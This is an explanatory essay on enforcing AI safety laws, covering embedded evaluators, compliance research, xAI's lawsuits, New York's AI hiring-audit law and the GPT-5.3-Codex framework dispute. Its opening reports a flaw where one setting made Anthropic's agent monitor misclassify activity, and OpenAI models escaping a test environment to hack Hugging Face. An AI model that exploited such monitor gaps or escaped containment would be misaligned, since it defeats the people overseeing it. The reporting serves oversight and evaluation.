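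In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity and much less likely to monitor them. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model from outside would probably not have found it.

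In July and August 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They asked for extra records when the first set was too limited. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

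The chief executives of both developers have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised to do so continuously. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can limit what assessors see or stop inviting them. Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause as one way to reassure nervous developers, but such a clause could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings and so suppress the reports that outsiders most need to read.

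Their own recommendations are stricter. They want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text. A developer that refused a request for access would have to give the evaluators a reason.

Assessors who stay in the building may also hear things that no document records. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to tell assessors informally about worries they haven't raised with management. However, SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, so an assessor who reported a violation would probably have to rely on the contract for protection.

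The two visits are good evidence that embedded assessors can find faults, although Charnock and colleagues' account of them relies mainly on METR's own reports. The visits were too short to show whether assessors can keep a company's testing from declining over several years, and they leave open whether assessors would stay independent. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer, as Gujarat's auditors did on the factories that hired them. So does an assessor who hopes for a job with the developer. In banking, American law addresses this second problem with a one-year ban on certain senior examiners doing paid work for a bank they have supervised.

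### Do employees have a villager's reasons to check?

Villagers who ruin their forest have to live with the result. In the Colombian game, the eight players bore all the damage from their own cutting. If an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, most of the victims will probably have no connection with the developer. If a company with 4,000 employees caused harm that fell evenly on 40 million Californians, including its staff, the employees would bear 0.01 per cent of it. They may also own shares that gain value when a model launches on time.

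Forests News' *The riddle of when rules and rights conserve forests* lists conditions that help villagers manage a forest well, and several of them may be missing in an AI company. It notes that local people sometimes have no interest in regulating the forest. When they do, it helps if the forest is small enough to monitor easily and if the political system favours people who want sustainable use over those with a strong stake in unsustainable use. If a safety team reports to the executive responsible for the launch date, the company instead gives more power to someone with a stake in launching on time.

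Employees have some reasons of their own to check whether safety practices are followed. Some join a safety team because they fear the harms it is supposed to prevent, and a disaster could destroy the company and make employees' shares worthless. But an employee can't lose more than her shares are worth, however many people are hurt.

Villagers also get earlier warning of their mistakes, because they can see fresh stumps and mud in the river long before the forest is gone. If an AI team skips a biological test, the model works just as well for ordinary customers, so people may not notice a problem until someone misuses it.

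Large profits may also overwhelm even committed local monitors. In Chhatre and Agrawal's data, the most valuable forests were less likely to regenerate, even where local enforcement was strict. This is only an association, but the pressure on monitors could be greater in AI, because a frontier model may be worth far more to its developer than any of those forests was to a village.

Still, an evaluator who shares in the profits may know which tests her team skipped. If she tells the Attorney General, someone who gains nothing from the launch decides whether to sue.

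## Do people keep a rule they accept as legitimate when nobody is watching?

Colleagues and inspectors can't watch every test, so a mandate depends partly on people who would follow it unobserved. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that many people obey a rule even when punishment is unlikely because they see the authority behind it as legitimate. In his account, they see it that way largely because officials treat people fairly, by listening, staying neutral, explaining their decisions and showing respect.

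### Tyler's panel in Chicago

In the spring of 1984, Tyler's interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents for interviews of about 25 minutes each. They asked people what they thought of the police and courts, what contact they had had with either in the past year, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. A year later they interviewed a random 804 of the same people again, which let Tyler study how changes in attitude related to changes in behaviour.

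Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* summarises his research on whether people obey the law because they fear being caught, see the authorities as legitimate or believe that breaking it is wrong. He found that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance, and in the book he concluded that both mattered more than fear of punishment.

Legitimacy and morality would have different effects at an AI developer. An evaluator who thinks it wrong to release an untested model would test it even if no law required it. An evaluator who finds the tests pointless, but accepts California's right to require them, would run them only because of the law, so her work depends on her belief in that right.

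Tyler's survey relied on what people told an interviewer about their own offences. Someone who likes to appear respectable may exaggerate both her respect for the police and her good behaviour. The evidence on how officials treated people came from only part of the sample, 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second. Cause could also run the other way, since a driver who speeds every day gets stopped more often and may come to resent the police for it.

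Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, found that surveys consistently linked fair treatment to legitimacy, and mostly linked legitimacy to compliance. Their main objection was that there was little evidence that changing how police behave would change how citizens behave. Thacher, in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, reached much the same conclusion about three decades of research.

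Tyler replied that experiments and causal studies from other fields were enough to justify reform, according to *Procedural Justice Theory and Public Policy* (2017), the introduction to their exchange. He and his colleagues had already argued in a 2015 review that the alternative, surveillance and sanctions, had cost a great deal and produced mixed results. Posch has since supplied some of the missing evidence, using a randomised trial in Scotland and several experiments with online participants to find that fair treatment affects how legitimate people think the police are. It is less certain that fair treatment also makes people obey the law. Nagin and Telep's 2020 update, which included newer studies, still found a lack of evidence for a causal link to compliance.

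Tyler's evidence makes it plausible that legitimacy affects compliance, but it doesn't show how much more companies would comply if a legislature consulted them more respectfully, or how much less monitoring they would then need.

### Rules with weak penalties in the laboratory

Economists have tried to measure the effect of a rule separately from the effect of its penalty, mostly using public-good games. In these games, each player can keep money or pay it into a fund that benefits the whole group. The group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does better by keeping the money.

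Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, told players that they had to contribute a stated minimum, but the incentives behind the rule were too weak to make a selfish player contribute. The researchers varied the minimum while holding the incentive for each extra unit constant, so a player who thought only about money had no reason to contribute more when the minimum was higher. Players contributed more anyway.

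The effect faded as contributions fell over successive rounds, much as they did in the Colombian firewood game. When the researchers unexpectedly raised the minimum, contributions recovered temporarily, then declined again. Lowering it did not alter the decline. A legislature that tightens a neglected safety rule might therefore see compliance rise and mistake a temporary improvement for a lasting one.

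In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) tested a sanction too small to deter a selfish player. It raised contributions only a little when they imposed it from outside, but a great deal when groups adopted it by vote. Players who saw their group vote for the rule expected the others to cooperate, and people tended to obey when they expected many others to.

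Groups that vote for a rule may already contain more people inclined to cooperate. Suppose that people who favour a rule cooperate 70 per cent of the time under it and people who oppose it cooperate 30 per cent of the time, whether the group chose the rule or had it imposed. A group of four that adopts the rule by three votes to one will average 60 per cent, while a group that splits two to two and has the rule imposed will average 50 per cent. Comparing the two groups would suggest that voting raised cooperation by ten percentage points, even though it had no effect.

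In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested whether a fine raises cooperation more when a group chooses it than when a computer imposes it. Players voted on whether to add a fine for taking advantage of a cooperative partner. A computer then decided at random whether the vote would count. If it didn't count, the computer chose at random whether to add the fine. The players learned whether their group or the computer had made the choice. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in who had chosen it. The fine raised cooperation about 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it.

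This is much stronger evidence than the Chicago survey that the origin of a rule can change behaviour by itself, but it is narrower. The players were in a laboratory for a short time. The fine was large enough to make cooperating the best reply to a partner who cooperated, and the computer applied it every time. Nobody tested whether people keep following a voted rule for years without checks, which is what a lightly monitored mandate would need.

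### A fine for late parents

Weak penalties can also do harm. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at those centres roughly doubled. There was no such change at the other four centres. When the six centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed high.

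One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and then came to think of the fine as the price of a service. Another is that they hadn't known what would happen if they were often late. They might have feared that the centre would refuse their child, and then learned from the $3 fine that the worst penalty was quite mild. In that case, parents lowered the penalty they expected, as the firm in the learning model did, and their moral feelings need not have changed.

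The study is too narrow to prove that fines backfire, though people often cite it as proof. A private centre set the fine, and nobody told the parents that they had broken a law. The fine was also tiny, and a charge of 500 shekels would presumably have made most parents arrive on time. Legal fines can work quite differently, as they did at the plants that Shimshack and Ward studied. Teachers also saw every late parent, so a lack of monitoring didn't cause the rise in lateness.

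The study does show that people judge how seriously to take a rule by its penalty. SB 53's $1 million cap on fines might reassure a developer that had feared a harsher penalty, even if nobody has paid a fine yet.

### Would a company behave like this?

A company has no beliefs of its own, so its compliance depends on the beliefs of the people who run it and work for it. An evaluator who accepts the law can run the full set of tests at the company's expense, so obeying is easier for her than for a driver who arrives late because she kept to the speed limit. But the tests use up budget and can delay the launch, and the manager responsible for both can usually overrule her.

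Heyes doubted that conscience explains much corporate compliance, because competition makes it harder for a manager to keep a rule he accepts as legitimate. Players in Tyran and Feld's experiment obeyed when they expected others to. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one rival that openly ignores a rule could change what every other manager expects. The small number could also help, since each company can watch the others closely and may comply if the rest do.

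Developers don't vote on the laws that bind them, although they lobby. SB 53 does let each developer write its own safety framework, and a manager may feel more bound by a promise his company wrote than by a rule California legislators wrote. But the players in the experiments chose one rule for the whole group, and they learned something about everyone else from the vote. A developer writes its framework alone, learns nothing about its rivals' intentions by doing so, and can later loosen it.

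### xAI's suit against California

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, openly denies that California may impose one of its AI rules, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Since 1 January 2026, the law has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a high-level summary of its training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. The law requires disclosure rather than a safety practice, but *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, links the two. It argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against weapons misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so unless the developer discloses its data.

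The act sets no penalty of its own. California would probably sue under its general unfair competition law, and its justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers made three constitutional arguments:

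- The law takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, because rivals could use the summary to find data they lack.
- It compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- It is too vague, since it doesn't define a "dataset" or explain how much detail a summary needs.

If the first two arguments are right, the state has no authority to demand the information, at least without paying for it. This goes further than a dispute over what a framework's wording requires.

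The day after suing, xAI published a short disclosure, which its lawyers described as a precaution that revealed no trade secrets. They also argued that the law's vagueness would push developers to disclose too much, but xAI itself responded by disclosing little and asking a court whether it had to do more.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found the vagueness argument premature and the trade-secret argument too abstract because xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unusual. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but an injunction requires that success be likely. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

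The Ninth Circuit, an appeal court, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty remained in force.

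The judges' reasoning could affect other AI laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling on free speech would endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The case could weaken those laws even if xAI loses. If the judges uphold AB 2013 under the intermediate test that Bernal used, rather than the more lenient one California prefers, other companies would have a stronger basis for suing.

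xAI was more forthcoming in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, follows the European Commission's template for the AI Act. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* calls it the company's first and notes that it places the model in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. Deterrence could explain the difference, because the Commission was about to gain the power to fine companies, whereas AB 2013 names no fine. But xAI may also have found the European rule clearer or less intrusive, since the template leaves less doubt about how much detail is enough and asks for broad size bands, which reveal little. One company's behaviour can't separate these explanations.

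### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump has also disputed the states' authority. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force was to challenge laws on grounds including that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

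The order did not cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains that creating a task force doesn't change what companies must do. Congress can override state law by statute, but the president was trying to do it through litigation. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that without Congress the president had no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws.

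The order and xAI's other lawsuits still had consequences, which differed from state to state.

| State measure | Challenge | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013, training-data summaries | xAI sued in December 2025 | In force; appeal heard, no decision by 28 November |
| Colorado SB24-205, discrimination by AI systems | xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined | Legislature replaced it in May, before it took effect |
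| Minnesota HF 1606, ban on AI tools that "undress" people in images | xAI sued in July 2026 | Took effect in August; court refused an injunction and xAI appealed |
| Utah HB 286, safety plans from frontier developers | White House wrote to the state Senate's leader in February 2026 | Never became law; sponsor plans to bring it back |

No court had blocked any of the four measures. Two fell, both in state legislatures. Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House called the Utah bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators may have had other reasons too, so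 it is hard to know how much effect the pressure had. It didn't stop states in general, which were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. In November, one of its two sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. At a debate on 1 December, the head of an industry group argued for a single standard, saying that differing rules burden small firms most, while EPIC's director wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

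### Does contesting a rule weaken it?

A lawsuit against a law can affect a manager's decision even if he doesn't doubt the law's legitimacy. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is an even chance that a court will strike down the law before anyone can fine the company. That halves the expected penalty, weakening deterrence as much as halving the fine would, and doubles the break-even probability of punishment from 0.2 to 0.4. The company may also put off hiring a permanent testing team for a duty that might not last.

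Doubts about a rule's legitimacy could also weaken compliance. When the federal government tells companies that state rules are excessive, a manager who wants to skip a test has a respectable reason to give his staff. If a prominent rival is also fighting the rules in court, he may expect other companies to comply less. The voting experiments make these effects plausible, but nobody has measured them among AI developers.

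On the other hand, a company that sues is asking an authority to decide rather than quietly ignoring the rule. It has to state its objections in public and let the government answer them. Judge Bernal took xAI's free-speech claim seriously, and Judge Forrest's question about the limits of state power deserves an answer whoever wins. Tyler's theory suggests that a fair hearing could make the losing side more willing to comply. Managers also have less reason to expect a law to disappear once it has survived a challenge.

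The behaviour of companies that didn't sue partly supports this defence. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries under AB 2013. But *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, reports that several other major developers had published nothing by early 2026. If that is right, xAI did more to comply while challenging the law in court than some companies that never objected to it.

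Courts that insist on early challenges also shorten the period in which companies can treat a duty as provisional. The Minnesota court refused xAI an injunction mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law's signing to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). California's case has moved more slowly. AB 2013 had been in force for almost 11 months when the appeal judges were last considering it, and they were deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the main case continued.

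xAI's conduct after a final ruling will be more informative than its decision to sue. If California wins and the company then publishes a fuller summary before anyone threatens it with a penalty, it will have contested the rule and accepted the answer. If it leaves its disclosure of December 2025 unchanged, California will have to find out whether its unfair-competition law is enough to make it comply.

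## What happened under AI rules that went unenforced?

California's training-data rule has been in force for less than a year. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote, has a longer record. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023. About four months after that date, university researchers checked how employers had responded, and state auditors later examined the department's first two years of enforcement.

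### The duty and its exit

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results on the employer's website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure. But a rejected candidate could cite it in a discrimination claim.

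The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

Suppose two companies buy the same software for scoring job applications. The first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the score and 30 per cent each on an interview and a work sample, so its tool falls under the law. The second weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the other two, so it needs no audit. The two companies might reject nearly all the same people, and an applicant could not tell which one had to publish an audit.

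Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the test. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

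| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample was also largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of lower-paid workers may behave differently.

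Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the employers had a duty to publish anything, so they reject reading the table as evidence that 95 per cent broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit that it kept private or posted where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether the absence of a report is a violation.

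The compliance rate depends on how many employers used tools that fell under the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of no reliable figure for this. If 10 per cent of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used them, about 27 owed a report, and the 14 reports would mean that roughly half complied. If 60 per cent did, about 160 owed one, and only 9 per cent complied.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, but the researchers had no power to inspect their hiring systems to check. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply. It had obeyed the law and so had no report to publish, but a student searching its website couldn't have distinguished it from a company that ignored the law.

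### Why the published audits looked so good

Across the reports, 377 of 386 impact ratios were 0.8 or higher. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

An employer that weighs only money could have good reason to withhold a poor result. Suppose publishing it adds a 5 per cent chance of a discrimination case that would cost $2 million, which works out to $100,000 on average. Staying silent for a year could bring fines of up to about $547,000, so silence is cheaper unless the chance of the full fine exceeds about 18 per cent. An employer with a good result doesn't face this trade-off, so it publishes.

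If many employers reason this way, the public will see mostly favourable audits, however biased the tools are. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that this had happened, but they knew of one employer that posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it. The employer might have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

The department's rules also let employers omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data from their reports, because ratios based on so few people are unreliable. Employers left out 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

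The law's designers expected applicants to use the reports to decide where to apply, which would pressure employers to choose fairer tools. But the trained students often couldn't find a report within half an hour, and none of the reports they found explained its figures well enough to guide an applicant. Even an employer that followed every instruction might therefore have done little to advance the law's purpose. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends.

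### How few complaints reached the department

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had received few. She also said that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given them no new resources when it passed the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

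The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, looked into why there were so few complaints. The resulting audit, Report 2024-N-6, was published in December 2025 and covered July 2023 to June 2025 (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The auditors concluded that the department had no effective system for enforcing the law.

Part of the problem was the city's 311 hotline. When the auditors called it with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the tester to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department's website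 also didn't clearly explain how to complain.

Better call handling would fix only some of this. A candidate is most likely to complain if she knows that software helped to reject her, and she would normally learn that from the required notice, so an employer that skips the notice also makes a complaint less likely. Suppose employers wrong 200 candidates, one in ten of them realises it, and one in five of those calls the hotline. If three of the resulting four calls never reach the department, it receives one complaint for 200 violations.

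The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The low number of complaints gives that view little support, though it would give more if most wronged candidates knew what had happened to them and could get a complaint through to the department.

### One problem or 17

The department once checked employers without waiting for complaints. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

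Both reviews covered the same companies, so the auditors evidently found more problems because they looked harder or read the rules more strictly. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and had arranged for expert help from the city's technology office, but the auditors found that it had used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But if all 17 were real, and the one problem the department found was among them, its review caught about 6 per cent of them. The invented firm in the learning model kept testing only while it expected at least a 20 per cent chance of punishment. Reviews with that catch rate wouldn't keep the firm testing even if the department reviewed every employer every year.

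The choice of companies also limited what either review could find. The department had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed the companies because they had published audits. The reviews could therefore reveal paper compliance, such as a posted audit by someone who wasn't independent, but not employers that had ignored the law completely, since those employers couldn't appear on the list.

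It is unclear whether the department had the power to look further. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no powers to investigate proactively or demand records. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors said the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The two views may concern different steps. The department needs no special power to read a company's website, and it had already done so for 32 companies. It would need more authority to make a silent employer reveal how much weight it gives a tool's score.

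### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and record complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

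These promises should help the department better handle the cases it already sees. They do much less about the employer that publishes nothing and tells nobody, a case that neither Wright and colleagues nor the auditors could measure.

The department has since had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the city plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September 2026, Levine announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The division could supply much of the expertise Mayuga said the department lacked.

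The department can impose serious penalties. In Levine's largest case so far, the food delivery company DoorDash agreed in September to pay $131.5 million over alleged violations of the city's laws on delivery workers. The company must also support a system that lets workers send trip details straight to the department. But delivery workers know when a payment is late or missing, while rejected job applicants may not know that an employer used software.

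Most of the attention to hiring software has come through general policy. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that three city agencies issued a joint statement on AI enforcement in the autumn. WilmerHale describes the department's statement as a warning against algorithmic decisions that harm consumers or workers. In October, the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from avoiding liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology.

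A bill announced the same month, the POWER Act, would let individuals, workers and non-profit organisations sue over unlawful practices. Local Law 144 gives job seekers no such right. If the final act covered hiring tools, a candidate could sue without waiting for the department, although she would still have to find out that an employer had used such a tool.

Law firms now tell employers to expect stricter enforcement. DLA Piper predicted it in January, before the new division existed, and National Law Review warned in June that little visible enforcement didn't mean low risk. Such warnings might persuade some employers to comply, but if the learning model is right, the effect will fade unless penalties follow.

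### Europe's year without fines

New York could penalise employers but seldom did. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models were required to publish summaries of their training data a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August 2026. Because the duty itself stayed the same, comparing compliance before and after that date is a useful test of whether enforcement powers matter.

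xAI's first European summary fits the idea that they do, because it appeared 25 days before the Commission gained its powers. But it covered a new model, and the AI Act gives models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so the release could explain the timing just as well.

Companies also knew from the start that the Commission would gain the power to fine them in August 2026. That gave managers a reason to prepare in the spring, so comparing July with September would miss any earlier improvement. The year without fines is therefore evidence about delayed enforcement, and doesn't show what companies would have done if they had expected the Commission never to gain that power.

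According to published accounts, the Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, within four weeks of its powers taking effect. The recipients included more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary, a year after the duty to do so began. That number suggests poor adoption, but it can't be turned into a rate of violation. Some of the companies may have offered only older models, and others may have believed that the act didn't cover them.

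Still, the Commission asked silent companies for an explanation, whereas New York's system waited for someone to complain. A company that answers must either produce a summary or say why it doesn't owe one, and the Commission can then dispute that reason. If many of the 30 companies publish summaries soon afterwards without any change in their models, the requests will be the most likely cause, much as individual letters from the FDA prompted Acceleron and Ocugen to post their clinical trial results.

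### A government that reports on itself

Public bodies have disclosure duties too, and an agency that reports on its own AI has little reason to fear a fine. New York City publishes a yearly report under Local Law 35 on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The city relies on the agencies to report their tools, according to City & State (2026). A spokesman for the city's technology office told City & State that the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. He was responding to a separate state audit of how the city governs its use of AI.

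A record number of reported tools could mean that agencies use more AI, that they report it more fully, or both. Suppose they used 100 tools in one year and reported 60, then used 200 the next year and reported 90. The published list would grow by half while the share of tools it covered fell from 60 to 45 per cent. To notice the decline, someone would have to look for tools that agencies had left out, for example by comparing the list with the city's software contracts.

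### Did any of these practices decline?

The evidence from New York points mainly to weak adoption, though its extent is unknown. The 17 potential violations also suggest that some employers complied only on paper. Neither finding shows erosion, because Wright and colleagues measured compliance only once, in the law's first months, and the state auditors examined a different and much smaller group. The employer that removed its report is the only one known to have started and then stopped, and it may have had a lawful reason.

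Europe's experience looks like late adoption rather than erosion, because a company that had never published a summary by August 2026 couldn't have stopped publishing them. The growing list of tools at New York's city agencies doesn't show a decline either, though one could have occurred even as the list grew.

When an authority barely checks a new rule from the start, poor adoption may be the expected result, rather than erosion, which requires a period of real compliance first. Most employers had never commissioned a bias audit before Local Law 144, so they had no habit to lose and no staff already doing the work. Clinical trial sponsors were in a similar position when their detailed reporting rule took effect, and the share that reported on time soon levelled off and did not later fall.

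Some New York employers did post audit reports at first, and researchers could check whether they kept up their audits. Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, and Wright and colleagues published an archive of what they found in 2023. Researchers could return to the 18 employers that had posted reports, ask which still use the same kind of tool, and check the date of each one's latest audit. If most of those still using one had let their audits lapse, that would be erosion. The department couldn't have noticed in the first two years, because it didn't routinely track when employers' audits were due.

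## Are frontier AI developers following the safety frameworks the law binds them to?

Under New York's hiring law, outsiders couldn't tell which of the employers that posted no report were required to post one. California's SB 53 gives outsiders more to check, because it requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks as well as follow them. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group checked OpenAI's newest model against the company's framework and accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule.

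### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, without the safeguards called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework calls for special safeguards on models in this category, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

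OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require those safeguards for this model. It called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to that report, the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, so it said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

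Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since one of its less advanced models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the claim remains an allegation.

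### When the company writes the rule

A court deciding this dispute would first have to settle what the clause means. If a "high" cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards, the state could rely on the rating OpenAI announced. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the state would have to show that it does, and OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess that.

Only OpenAI's staff know what they meant by the clause, so everyone else has to rely on its wording. Courts often interpret ambiguous insurance policies against the insurers that drafted them, and doing the same with safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. But judges are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and SB 53 doesn't specify which approach to take. Its exemption for good-faith statements might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but wouldn't necessarily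 excuse a failure to follow the framework.

OpenAI also holds most of the evidence on autonomy. It relied on tests that it considers reasonable proxies and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and that the proxy tests catch 70 per cent of the models that have it and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the outsider's estimate from 50 to 23 per cent. At 23 per cent, the company could skip the safeguards if its framework requires them only once it has found autonomy, but not if the framework requires them until it has ruled autonomy out. The Midas Project's argument assumes the second, stricter version. In court the state would normally have to prove the violation, so doubt about the model's abilities would tend to help OpenAI.

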